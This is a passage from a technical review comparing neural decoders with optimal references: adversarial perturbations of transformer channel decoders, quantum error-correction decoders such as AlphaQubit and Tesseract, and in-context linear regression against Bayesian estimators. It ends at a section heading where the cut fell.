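In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to the received signal that would make a transformer decoder fail, whereas the tests described so far changed the noise without targeting a particular decoder. On an LDPC code at 6 dB, the strongest changes raised the frame error rate of the transformer decoder ECCT from about one in 11,000 blocks to one in 17. The same changes raised the rate for sum-product decoding from one in 15,000 to one in 10,000. Lei and colleagues suggest that learned decoders may achieve their gains by giving up robustness. But they did not search for changes that would make the classical decoders fail, and they did not test an optimal decoder, which would have shown how much of the damage was unavoidable.

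### Random, universal and per-sample perturbations

Lei and colleagues trained ECCT and CrossMPT in Gaussian noise at 2 to 8 dB. They tested both on two polar codes, (64,48) and (128,64), and two LDPC codes, (49,24) and (121,60), at 4, 5 and 6 dB, with a million test blocks per code. To each received signal y they added a perturbation δ whose Euclidean length was at most 0.001 times that of y. They chose δ in three ways.

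- A random perturbation points in a random direction.
- A universal perturbation is a single vector, the same for every block, chosen to raise the decoder's average loss. It resembles persistent interference or a hardware fault.
- A per-sample perturbation is computed separately for each block, using the transmitted codeword and the received signal. The strongest version takes twenty small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. No real interferer would know this much.

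The search needs gradients, but the transformers' syndrome input jumps whenever a reading changes sign. Lei and colleagues smoothed the jumps by adding Gaussian noise and averaging the gradients over several draws.

The table gives the number of blocks per frame error on the (121,60) code at 6 dB. Lei and colleagues computed the universal and per-sample perturbations against ECCT and reused them on the other decoders.

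| Decoder | Unperturbed | Random | Universal | Per-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

In the unperturbed column, ECCT was less accurate than sum-product on this code at all three SNRs, so there is little evidence that it traded robustness for accuracy. CrossMPT was slightly better than sum-product, but at 6 dB the difference was about 59 failures against 67, which could easily be chance. Both classical decoders also stopped after ten rounds, half as many as in the tests by Lau and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this study.

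Some other figures are even less reliable. Lei and colleagues report one error in 970,000 blocks for a diffusion-based decoder on the (128,64) polar code at 6 dB, which is a single failure in about a million blocks. Under the per-sample perturbations, the same decoder did worse in weaker noise, failing once in 220 blocks at 6 dB but once in 750 at 5 dB. For ECCT under the universal perturbation, the main results give one error in 200 blocks, while the transfer results, used in the table above, give one in 800.

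### Attacking the classical decoder directly

In the table, perturbations designed for ECCT also work on CrossMPT but mostly fail on belief propagation. This is evidence that the two transformers share weaknesses. It is only weak evidence about the worst case for belief propagation, because a perturbation that pushes the signal across ECCT's decision boundary may not point towards another decoder's boundary.

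Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, had the same problem even though their comparison included an exact optimum. They designed a perturbation against one neural communication system and applied it to another, and to a (7,4) Hamming code with ML decoding. The Hamming code did about as well under the attack as under random noise of the same power, and they concluded that classical schemes are more robust. The perturbation had a quarter of the signal's power, so for seven symbols of ±1 its length could be up to 1.33. The ML decoder's nearest decision boundary is √3 ≈ 1.73 from each codeword, so an attack aimed at that boundary could have removed about three quarters of the margin for at least some messages.

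Lei and colleagues had ways to attack belief propagation. The method in *Friendly Attacks to Improve Channel Coding Reliability* (2024) takes gradients through belief propagation to find small changes that help the decoder, and reversing their sign would give harmful ones. Coding theorists had studied the decoder's worst cases long before that. *Instanton-based Techniques for Analysis and Reduction of Error Floors of LDPC Codes* (Chilappagari, Chertkov and colleagues, 2009) describes ways to find instantons, the most probable noise patterns that make a decoder fail. In Gaussian noise, shorter patterns are more probable, so an instanton is also the smallest perturbation that makes the decoder fail when there is no other noise.

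An ordinary gradient attack on belief propagation can fail because the gradient nearly vanishes, so its failure does not show that the decoder is robust. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked two neural radio receivers that pass their LLRs to a belief propagation decoder with ten rounds. Standard attacks through the whole chain did little more harm than random noise of the same power. The cause was the tanh function in the check rule, which is almost flat for confident inputs. At an LLR of 10, the slope of tanh(L/2) is about 0.0001. In one receiver, the gradient shrank by a factor of about 10,000 between the first round and the fifth, leaving almost no information about how to change the signal.

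Saini and colleagues then tried two other objectives. One adds up the errors after every round, so that the early rounds supply a usable gradient. The other ignores the decoder and targets the LLRs that enter it. Both raised the block error rate by a factor of 10 to 10,000 at the same power. The perturbations were much stronger than those of Lei and colleagues and exploited the neural receiver in front of the decoder, so these factors do not measure how fragile belief propagation is on its own. However, the results show that a failed gradient attack is poor evidence of robustness.

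### The worst-case shift for an optimal decoder

For ML decoding, we can calculate the effect of a worst-case shift without running an attack. If two codewords differ in d places, their transmitted signals are 2√d apart, and the ML boundary lies halfway between them, √d from each. The decoder prefers the wrong one if the noise in that direction exceeds √d. This has probability Q(√d/σ), where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. A shift of length e straight towards the wrong codeword leaves a margin of √d − e, so the probability becomes

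Q((√d − e)/σ).

No other shift of the same length does more damage to this pair.

For the (121,60) code at 6 dB, the noise variance is 0.253, so σ is 0.503, and the received signal has a typical length of √(121 × 1.253) = 12.3. The value of e is less clear because the formula and the text in Lei and colleagues differ. The formula limits the ratio of lengths to 0.001, which gives e = 0.0123. The text describes the perturbation as a thousandth of the signal energy. Since energy is the square of length, this allows a length ratio of √0.001, or 0.032, which gives e = 0.39. The table shows how much each limit raises the pairwise error.

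| Limit on the perturbation | e | Increase for d = 10 | Increase for d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 of the length | 0.0123 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.001 of the energy | 0.39 | about 110 times | about 380 times |

The value d = 10 is only an illustration. The code in the test is probably the array code of the same length and dimension. Rosnes, Ambroze and Tomlinson (2012), in *On the Minimum/Stopping Distance of Array Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, found by exhaustive search that this array code has a minimum distance of 16.

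ECCT's error rate rose about 650-fold under the per-sample attack. If the attack limited the perturbation's length, an optimal decoder's error rate would barely have risen, and nearly all of the increase was due to the network. If it limited the perturbation's energy, even an optimal decoder's error rate could have risen 110-fold for d = 10 or 380-fold for d = 16. ECCT's increase would then be only about six times as large as the optimal decoder's for d = 10, or twice as large for d = 16.

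The error rates behind these ratios differ greatly. At d = 16, the probability of confusing one particular pair of codewords is about 10^-15 before the shift and 4 × 10^-13 after the larger shift. Even if every codeword had a million neighbours at that distance, they would cause fewer than one error in a million blocks. The optimal decoder's error rate may therefore rise by a large factor and still be tiny, while ECCT fails on one block in 17.

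### Limits that apply to every decoder

A fairer measure of fragility would compare ECCT with decoders that start from the same error rate. Two standard theorems about Gaussian noise make this possible. Suppose a decoder fails on a fraction p of unperturbed blocks, and let Q(t) = p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that adding the same vector of length e to every block cannot raise any decoder's failure rate above Q(t − e/σ). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the best per-sample attack of length e always raises it to at least Q(t − e/σ). A decoder with a single flat boundary attains both bounds.

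For ECCT, p is 1 in 11,000 and t is 3.74. With e = 0.0123, a universal perturbation could raise the failure rate by at most 10 per cent. Lei and colleagues report a 14-fold rise in one table and a 55-fold rise in the other, so their perturbations cannot have been that short. With e = 0.39, at most one block in 670 could fail, which is consistent with the reported rate of one in 800 but not with the reported rate of one in 200. On the (49,24) code, at most one block in about 1,500 could fail under the energy limit, but they report one in 270. Sampling error is far too small to explain these differences.

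The effect of the random perturbations is also hard to explain. Adding a random vector with a thousandth of the signal energy raises the noise variance by about 0.5 per cent, or 0.02 dB. ECCT's error rate falls about 80-fold between 5 and 6 dB, so a 0.02 dB change should raise it by about 10 per cent, but the reported rate tripled. Either the perturbations were larger than both descriptions imply, or the perturbed tests differed from the unperturbed ones in some other way.

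The isoperimetric limit also applies to the classical decoder. If the perturbations had a thousandth of the signal energy, a per-sample attack designed for sum-product would make it fail on at least one block in about 870. Its reported rate of one in 10,000 would then be less than a tenth of its worst-case rate. By the same calculation, any decoder with ECCT's unperturbed error rate would fail on at least one block in 670 under an attack designed for it. ECCT's rate of one in 17 is about 40 times higher, and a better-shaped decision boundary could in principle remove this excess fragility. The large gap between ECCT and sum-product in the published table reflects both the excess fragility and the fact that only ECCT was attacked.

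### Average and worst-case references

ML decoding remains the right reference for the average frame error rate. Against an attacker, the reference should be the lowest error rate that any decoder can guarantee for every allowed perturbation. ML decoding was not designed to minimise this rate, and for a code with many codewords another rule might achieve a slightly lower one. ML decoding still bounds the lowest guaranteed rate, which is at most ML decoding's own worst-case error rate and at least the isoperimetric limit calculated from ML decoding's average error rate.

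A receiver can learn a universal perturbation by averaging the noise over known test blocks. The perturbation shifts the mean of the noise by the same amount in every block, so a matched decoder subtracts it and loses nothing. With e = 0.39, the error in an estimate from 200 blocks is about as large as the perturbation itself. With 2,000 blocks, the energy left after subtracting the estimate is about a tenth of the perturbation's. A per-sample perturbation changes with the noise, so the receiver cannot remove it this way.

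*Analyzing Decoders for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) computes both the expected accuracy of several decoders and their worst-case accuracy when the assumed error rates may be off by 10 per cent. For one small code, the two measures rank the decoders differently.

*Maximum Likelihood (ML) Simulation Results* (Helmling, Scholl and colleagues, 2025) provides an exact average reference for the codes that Lei and colleagues used, in the form of ML error curves for the (49,24) and (121,60) array codes. Helmling, Scholl and colleagues formulate decoding as an integer program, as they explain in *Channel Codes Homepage*, and solve it exactly. On the perturbed signals, ordered statistics decoding could approximate ML decoding. Order 4 is roughly enough for d = 16, according to *Efficient Near Maximum-Likelihood Reliability-Based Decoding for Short LDPC Codes* (2023), and would require trying about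 524,000 candidates per block. That is slow for a million blocks but feasible for a few thousand.

### Training decoders for robustness

Neural networks do not have to be fragile in this way. The untrained network of Yuan and colleagues makes the same decisions as maximum-likelihood decoding, so it has the same worst case. When a code is too large for such a network, the usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds perturbed signals to the training data.

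*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests adversarial training on a neural decoder for a quantum code. A second network, trained to attack the decoder, succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time. After ten rounds of adversarial training, its success rate fell to 16.2 per cent, and the decoder's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. But a new attacker, trained from scratch against the improved decoder, found a different weak point, so the 16.2 per cent figure measures resistance to the old attacker only. Sadeghi and Larsson had warned in 2019 of both the loss of accuracy and the vulnerability to new attacks.

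*Where to Defend?* (2026) compares three forms of adversarial training in a larger communication system, which uses a transformer to transmit text. The attacker alters the system's internal values, which requires access to the device or its software, so the results may not carry over to interference on the radio channel.

Another approach is to train for a wide margin, the distance between typical signals and the decision boundary. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Channel Coding* (2024) describes such a method for channels whose noise distribution is unknown, with a bound on the expected error for new signals. A worst-case shift reduces the margin, so training to widen it is closer to the ML calculation than training on a fixed set of attacks.

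An attack on a decoder gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. Shen and Li's *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks* uses interval analysis, which follows the whole range of possible inputs through the network, to prove an upper bound on the damage from any perturbation within a given power range. If that bound is close to the damage from the best known attack, the worst case is known almost exactly. A wide gap could mean that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak, as with the vanishing gradients in belief propagation.

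## Decoders for quantum error correction

As with many classical block codes, the optimal decoder for a quantum code is usually too slow to run, so researchers test neural decoders against approximations to it. On data from a Google quantum processor, the neural decoder AlphaQubit made fewer errors than the most accurate approximation available. That approximation was near-optimal only for a model of the processor's noise, whereas AlphaQubit also learned from the real noise. For larger codes, even the approximations are too slow, and for one family of codes the claim that AlphaQubit 2 is near-optimal depends on a straight line drawn through two data points.

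### The surface code and its checks

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can hold a combination of 0 and 1, but it is far less reliable than an ordinary bit. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes*, put current error rates at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 per operation. Practical algorithms need rates of one in 10 billion or lower. To reach such rates, quantum codes spread one logical qubit over many physical ones. Each physical qubit can suffer a bit flip, which swaps 0 and 1, a phase flip, which reverses the sign between them, or both at once.

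Measuring the data qubits directly would destroy the stored state, so the computer measures only parity checks on small groups of them. In the surface code, the data qubits form a d × d grid. The d² − 1 helper qubits between them each measure a check on two or four neighbours. Half of the checks detect bit flips and half detect phase flips. The results of all the checks form the syndrome. The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check failing. A code of distance 3 uses 17 qubits, and one of distance 11 uses 241.

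The check readings can also be wrong, so the computer repeats them in cycles, which take about a microsecond each on superconducting hardware. The decoder looks for changes between successive readings of the same check. In the standard test, called a memory experiment, the computer stores a known logical value, runs n cycles and then reads out the data qubits. The decoder decides whether errors have flipped the logical value. If it is wrong in a fraction E of the runs, the logical error rate per cycle is

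½(1 − (1 − 2E)^(1/n)).

The formula allows for the fact that two logical flips cancel out. Even a decoder that guesses is right half the time.

### Many errors with one syndrome

The distance-3 code is small enough to decode by hand. Its nine data qubits are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row. The checks for bit flips cover qubits 1, 2, 4 and 5; qubits 5, 6, 8 and 9; qubits 3 and 6; and qubits 4 and 7. The checks for phase flips cover qubits 2, 3, 5 and 6; qubits 4, 5, 7 and 8; qubits 1 and 2; and qubits 8 and 9. If only bit flips occur and the check readings are perfect, there are 512 possible error patterns but only 16 syndromes, so each syndrome fits 32 patterns.

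Many of these patterns have the same effect on the stored state. A flip of qubit 1 and a flip of qubit 2 each make only the first check fail, so the decoder cannot distinguish them. It does not need to, because qubits 1 and 2 form a phase-flip check, and flipping all the qubits in such a check leaves the stored state unchanged. If the decoder corrects qubit 2 when the error was on qubit 1, the logical qubit is still intact. This property is called degeneracy. The 32 patterns for each syndrome fall into two classes of 16, and the decoder only has to find the right class. Choosing the wrong one flips the logical qubit, as flipping qubits 1, 4 and 7 would.

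For quantum codes, the ML rule therefore compares the total probabilities of the classes:

choose the class ℓ that maximises Σ Pr(E), summed over all errors E in class ℓ that fit the syndrome.

Cao and colleagues note that this rule minimises the probability of a logical error if the decoder's noise model is correct.

Suppose that qubit 5 flips with probability 2 per cent, every other qubit flips with probability 10 per cent, and the first two checks fail. A flip of qubit 5 alone would explain both failures, as would any of four pairs of flips that combine qubit 1 or 2 with qubit 8 or 9.

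| Class | Most likely patterns | All other patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the flip of qubit 5 | 27% | 8% | 35% |
| Contains the four pairs | 16% each | under 1% | 65% |

The most likely single error is a flip of qubit 5, but the maximum-likelihood (ML) rule chooses the other class because the errors in that class have a higher total probability. For this syndrome, a decoder that looks for the most likely error is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and the ML decoder is wrong 35 per cent of the time. Viterbi, which finds the most likely sequence, and BCJR, which finds the most likely value of each bit, can disagree for the same reason.

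### Exact decoding and its approximations

For general codes, calculating these sums is #P-hard, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Cao and colleagues describe an exception. If the graph that links errors to checks can be drawn on a flat surface without crossings, the sum equals the square root of a determinant, up to a constant. Computing the determinant takes time proportional to the cube of the graph's size. The method covers the surface code with independent bit flips and perfect readings. It also covers the simpler repetition code, which protects against only one kind of flip, even when every operation in the check circuit can fail. It does not cover the surface code with faulty circuits, because that code's graph extends over two dimensions of space and one of time.

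Minimum-weight perfect matching is the usual fast approximation. It treats each possible error as a link between two failed checks, or between a failed check and the edge of the grid, and finds the set of links with the lowest total weight. An error of probability p has weight ln((1 − p)/p). In the example, qubit 5 has a weight of 3.9 and each pair has a total weight of 4.4, so matching selects qubit 5. *Learning Neural Decoding with Parallelism and Self-Coordination for Quantum Error Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why matching is not optimal. It ignores degeneracy, as in this example, and it treats bit flips and phase flips as independent, although a single fault often causes both. Correlated matching partly corrects the second problem by adjusting the weights. Libra, a slower decoder, combines many different matching solutions.

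A tensor-network decoder approximates the ML sum itself. It represents each error probability and each check as a small table of numbers, called a tensor, and connects the tables that share a variable. Multiplying the tables together and summing over the shared variables gives the total for a class. The intermediate tables grow quickly, so after each step the decoder compresses them by keeping only the largest components, up to a limit called the bond dimension. A higher limit gives a more accurate sum, but the computation grows with the cube of the limit. Without compression, the computation generally grows exponentially with the network's tree width, a measure of how densely connected it is (*Quantum error correction and fault tolerance*, 2026).

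### AlphaQubit on data from the Sycamore processor

AlphaQubit is a recurrent network with transformer layers. It keeps a vector for each check and updates all the vectors after every cycle. Bausch, Senior and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Decode the Surface Code with a Recurrent, Transformer-Based Neural Network*, tested it on runs of up to 25 cycles from Google's Sycamore processor. They trained it on two billion simulated runs from a noise model fitted to half of the experimental data, fine-tuned it on 19,880 real runs from that half, and tested it on the other half.

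AlphaQubit's logical error rate per cycle was 2.901 per cent at distance 3 and 2.748 per cent at distance 5. The tensor-network decoder, previously the most accurate on this data, had rates of 3.028 and 2.915 per cent, so AlphaQubit made 4 to 6 per cent fewer errors per cycle. This is a small gain, since at these rates about 38 per cent of 25-cycle runs at distance 5 would end in a logical error with AlphaQubit and 39 per cent with the tensor network. But sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, which is about four standard errors at distance 3 and more than seven at distance 5.

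The tensor-network decoder could have fallen short because compression made its sums inaccurate or because its noise model was wrong. The later version of the study, *Learning high-accuracy error decoding for quantum processors* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2024), provides evidence that the noise model was the cause. When AlphaQubit had trained only on simulated runs from the noise model that the tensor-network decoder used, the two tied within the margin of error. AlphaQubit became the more accurate of the two after fine-tuning on real data. Cao and colleagues also report that a bond dimension of 30 was enough for the tensor-network result to converge on distance-5 experiments with 25 cycles, so compression probably reduced accuracy only a little.

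Part of the gain came from averaging 20 separately trained networks, which lowered the error rate by 0.03 percentage points at distance 3 and 0.08 at distance 5. Without averaging, the rates would be about 2.93 and 2.83 per cent, still below those of the tensor-network decoder.

The noise model treats its error mechanisms as independent, so it misses some patterns in real noise. A qubit can leak into a third state outside 0 and 1 and stay there for several cycles, causing a series of related check failures. Cross-talk between qubits can also produce errors in distant places at once. The turbo decoders that assumed Gaussian noise were mismatched in a similar way, but there the right noise distribution was available. Nobody has a complete noise distribution for a real quantum processor, so AlphaQubit has no matched reference and its distance from the true optimum is unknown.

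A simulation with leakage shows how much this kind of mismatch can matter. In the 2023 preprint, adding 0.1 per cent leakage at distance 7 raised AlphaQubit's error rate by about 30 per cent and correlated matching's by 60 to 80 per cent. However, AlphaQubit had trained on simulated leakage, while this version of matching had no information about it. The 2024 paper used a stronger baseline, in which correlated matching was tuned to the simulated noise and given the analogue measurement signals. Its error rate was still 1.25 times AlphaQubit's at distance 3, 1.4 times at distance 9 and 1.25 times at distance 11. These figures compare AlphaQubit only with matching, because the tensor-network decoder was too slow for the larger codes.

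Better noise estimates can also improve conventional decoders. *Differentiable Maximum Likelihood Noise Estimation for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) adjusts the noise model's parameters to maximise the probability of the observed syndromes. Cao and colleagues report that this reduced logical error rates by up to about 8 per cent on surface-code data. The comparison differs from the Sycamore one, but the gain is at least as large as AlphaQubit's advantage over the tensor-network decoder, so better noise parameters might remove some of that advantage.

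*Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) trained a small network on simulated noise based on a device's calibration data. Without fine-tuning on experimental runs, the network clearly beat standard matching on the real device and rivalled or beat correlated matching. The paper attributes the larger advantage on hardware to patterns such as leakage and cross-talk, which classical decoders handle poorly. But before fine-tuning, the network could not have learned any pattern missing from its simulated data.

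### AlphaQubit 2 on longer runs and at other noise levels

In December 2025, Senior, Edlich and colleagues presented AlphaQubit 2 in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. They trained and tested it mainly on simulated circuit noise, so the classical decoders could use the correct noise model. At distance 23, with the noise parameter at 0.15 per cent, its logical error rate was 7.3 × 10^-11 per cycle, close to Libra's and well below that of correlated matching. After fine-tuning, AlphaQubit 2 beat Libra on experimental data from Google's newer Willow chip. This fits the Sycamore results, where the network matched its reference on the assumed noise and beat it only after training on data from the device.

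The evidence that Libra is near-optimal is indirect. Senior and colleagues report that it performed similarly to Tesseract, a decoder that searches for the single most likely error, but they ran Tesseract only up to distance 11. At distance 23, they list 2.5 billion test runs of 120 cycles. AlphaQubit 2 would have failed in about 22 of them at its reported error rate, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.5 times the measured rate. With so few failures, a 20 or 30 per cent difference from Libra would be hard to detect unless both decoders processed the same runs.

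The training runs had at most 168 cycles, and the test runs had up to about a million. Like the recurrent decoder of Kim and colleagues, the network applies the same step throughout, so it can process runs of any length. Its error rate per cycle stayed stable at most distances but rose slightly at distances 19 and 23. Nobody can compute the optimal error rate per cycle here, but if the noise is the same in every cycle, that rate settles to a constant on long runs, so a lasting rise must come from the network. The size of the rise is uncertain because, at distance 23, the short-run error rate predicts only about 24 failures in the 300,000 runs of about a million cycles. Senior and colleagues suggest that training has not fully converged at the largest distances.

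They also varied the noise strength over at least a sixteen-fold range, without retraining the network or telling it the noise level, and report that the network performed well throughout at distance 11. The surface-code training data already covered a fourfold range, from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. A separate comparison at 0.1 per cent, where the network matched Libra, is therefore little evidence of generalisation, although Senior and colleagues cite it as confirmation.

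Changing only the noise strength is a mild shift, as in the tests with Gaussian noise. If all faults are equally likely, minimum-weight matching looks for the fewest faults at any noise level below 50 per cent, so a classical decoder frozen at 0.15 per cent might do well over much of the same range. Running one would show how difficult the test is.

### An extrapolated reference for the colour code

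Colour codes make some logical operations easier than surface codes do, but they are harder to decode. A single flip can make three checks of the same kind fail, whereas matching represents each error as a link between two checks. Senior and colleagues used Tesseract as the reference decoder for these codes.

*Tesseract* (Aghababaie Beni, Higgott and Shutty, 2025) searches for the most likely error. It starts with no errors and adds one at a time, always continuing from the set with the lowest estimated final cost. This estimate adds the cost of the errors so far to a lower bound on the cost of explaining the remaining failed checks. Because the bound is never too high, the first complete explanation is the most likely error. The search can take exponential time, so in practice Tesseract drops sets that leave too many failed checks unexplained and stops when its queue is full. These shortcuts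 can discard the most likely error. Even without them, Tesseract is not a maximum-likelihood decoder, because it does not add up the probabilities in each class.

In tests by Aghababaie Beni and colleagues, Tesseract was almost as accurate as an exact search for the most likely error on surface and colour codes at noise levels of 0.1 per cent or below. At 0.2 per cent, its error rate no longer fell as expected for larger codes, including a colour code of distance 11. A weak reference decoder can distort comparisons between codes as well as between decoders. Surface codes appeared to need 10 times as many qubits as an equivalent bivariate bicycle code with weaker decoders, but 14 to 19 times as many when Tesseract decoded both.

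Tesseract had similar trouble in the AlphaQubit 2 study. It performed poorly on the colour code at distance 11, where it needed a larger queue, and Senior and colleagues did not run it at larger distances. Instead, they estimated ideal performance there by extending a straight line through the logarithms of Tesseract's error rates at distances 5 and 7. AlphaQubit 2 followed this line closely up to distance 23 but missed it at distance 27, where its error rate was 8.0 × 10^-11 per cycle.

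Two points can't show whether the trend is straight, and extrapolating from them magnifies small errors. If the ratio between the error rates at distances 5 and 7 is off by 5 per cent, the estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6 at distance 23 and 1.7 at distance 27. Sampling error at the two points is probably small, because failures are common in small codes. The greater risk is that small codes follow a different trend from large ones, for example because a larger share of their qubits lies near an edge. If the optimal error rate falls faster at larger distances, it is below the line, and a network on the line is further from optimal than it appears. If it falls more slowly, it is above the line, and the network may be closer to optimal at distance 27 than its gap from the line suggests.

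For the colour code, the evidence therefore supports "near-optimal" in the ordinary sense only up to distance 7, where the network was close to a decoder that searches for the most likely error. From there to distance 23, "near-optimal" means that the error rate kept falling at the pace set by two small codes. This trend is useful evidence, because a network that failed to learn the larger codes would probably have deviated from it earlier, but it cannot rule out a gap of a factor of two.

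The network's own results suggest that the miss at distance 27 is real. Its error rate fell about 25-fold between distances 19 and 23, but only about 9-fold between 23 and 27. This comparison does not depend on Tesseract, although the value at distance 23 may rest on only 20 to 40 failures. Averaging provides stronger evidence. At distance 27, combining three networks gave an error rate about 80 times lower than that of the best single network. Averaging would gain nothing if each network already gave the correct probabilities, so the individual networks must have been far from optimal. For the surface code at distance 23, averaging two networks gave an error rate only about 12 per cent lower than that of the better one.

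Faster versions of Tesseract could replace part of the extrapolated line with measurements. *Accelerating the Tesseract Decoder for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) speeds up its software, and *Belief Propagation-Informed Tesseract Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026) uses belief propagation to guide the search. Reliable results at distances 9 and 11 would at least show whether the trend departs from a straight line.

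### How far exact references reach

Tensor networks can now approximate the maximum-likelihood sum for some kinds of correlated noise. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network decoding under inter-qubit correlated errors*, studied a surface code in which neighbouring data qubits can fail together. Many combinations of single and paired faults can then produce the same final error, and the obvious tensor network contains a table too large to use. They split this table into small ones, which is possible as long as the correlations link only a limited number of variables in each place.

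At distance 3, it is possible to sum over every error configuration directly, and the tensor network agreed with the exact sums to nine digits. At distance 15 a direct sum is impossible, so the test was whether the result changed with the bond dimension. Between bond dimensions of 12 and 16, the probability of the leading class changed by only 0.2 per cent. But in that example the leading class was about 900 times as probable as the next, so even a crude approximation would have chosen it. Accuracy matters most when two classes are almost equally probable, and convergence on an easy syndrome is weak evidence of accuracy in those cases.

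Yan and colleagues also estimated the threshold, the physical error rate below which larger codes give fewer logical errors. For codes around distance 15, it was about 2.57 per cent with the tensor network and 2.46 per cent with matching. Theoretical work puts the optimal threshold for infinitely large codes at about 2.88 per cent. Yan and colleagues attribute their lower estimate to the limited size of their codes, since the estimate was still rising with distance. This is a reason to be cautious about extending any trend from distances 5 and 7, although the code and noise here are different.

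Yan and colleagues simulate errors only on the data qubits. When check readings can also fail, the tensor network becomes three-dimensional and much harder to compress. Cao and colleagues describe a tensor-network decoder that handles faulty readings at distance 9 and makes about a fifth as many errors as matching, but they consider general circuit noise a formidable challenge. *Differentiable Maximum Likelihood Noise Estimation for Quantum Error Correction* demonstrates its tensor-network method on the surface code under circuit noise at distance 3 with three cycles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that truly optimal decoding of the surface code is feasible only for the smallest distances and numbers of cycles.

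The repetition code is the main case where an exact optimum is available under realistic circuit noise. Cao and colleagues report that exact decoding of Google's repetition-code data removed a significant part of an apparent floor in the logical error rate. Researchers had attributed the floor to the hardware, but part of it came from the matching decoder. Researchers could fully test a neural decoder for this code under distribution shift. They could train it on one set of circuit error rates, change the rates, and compare it with the exact decoder set to the old rates (the frozen optimum) and to the new rates (the matched optimum). The exact algorithm could provide both as long as the new noise still gives a graph without crossings.

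## In-context regression against Bayesian and least-squares estimators

In linear regression, simple formulas give both the frozen and the matched optimum. Researchers use linear regression to test transformers that must predict the next output from a few examples of an unknown rule. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained such transformers on only some of the possible rules. If the training range was wide enough, the transformers could handle every rule, and outside that range they beat the estimator that was optimal for the training conditions. By contrast, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found that making the targets ten times larger raised a transformer's squared error by a factor of 10^8, while a standard numerical solver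 remained accurate.

### Learning a rule from examples in the input

If the input to a language model contains "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", the model will usually continue with "Rome". It picks up the task from the examples, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

To study it where the optimum is known, researchers train small transformers on sequences of numbers. For each sequence they draw a new hidden rule w, a vector with d entries. They also draw inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each with d independent N(0,1) entries, and calculate the targets

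yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is Gaussian noise of variance σ², which may be zero. The transformer reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and predicts each target from the pairs before it. Because the rule changes with every sequence, the network has to infer it from the examples.

Suppose the prediction for a new input x is ŵ·x, where ŵ is an estimate of w. Its expected squared error, excluding noise in the target, is |ŵ − w|², the squared distance between the estimated rule and the true one.

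### Ridge regression, the finite-task estimator and least squares

For squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean of the target. Since the target is linear in w, this equals ŵ·x with ŵ the posterior mean of w, which depends on the prior distribution of the rules. If every entry of w is N(0,1), the posterior density of w is proportional to

exp(−|w|²/2 − Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/(2σ²)).

This is a Gaussian in w, so its mean is also its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

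ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the targets and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero, the mean of the prior.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the formula for the Bayesian estimator under a Gaussian prior with any mean and covariance. The formula depends on the prior and the noise variance but not on the distribution of the inputs, so the frozen and matched references are the same estimator if only the inputs shift. They differ if the rules or the noise level shift.

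In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) derive the optimal estimator for training on M equally common rules. It is the posterior mean, a weighted average of the rules. Each rule's weight is proportional to exp(−S/(2σ²)), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples.

Least squares uses no prior. It chooses the weight vector ŵ that minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy when there are at least d examples. With fewer, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. Without noise, d examples are enough to recover any w exactly.

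Suppose d = 1, the noise variance is 0.25, the true slope is 3, and the examples (x, y) are (1, 3.1) and (2, 5.8). Least squares gives (3.1 + 11.6)/5 = 2.94, and ridge regression gives 14.7/5.25 = 2.8. A finite-task estimator for the slopes 0.5 and 1.5 puts almost all its weight on 1.5, so its estimate is about 1.5. More examples would bring the least-squares and ridge estimates closer to 3, but the finite-task estimate can never exceed 1.5.

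### How close transformers come in their training conditions

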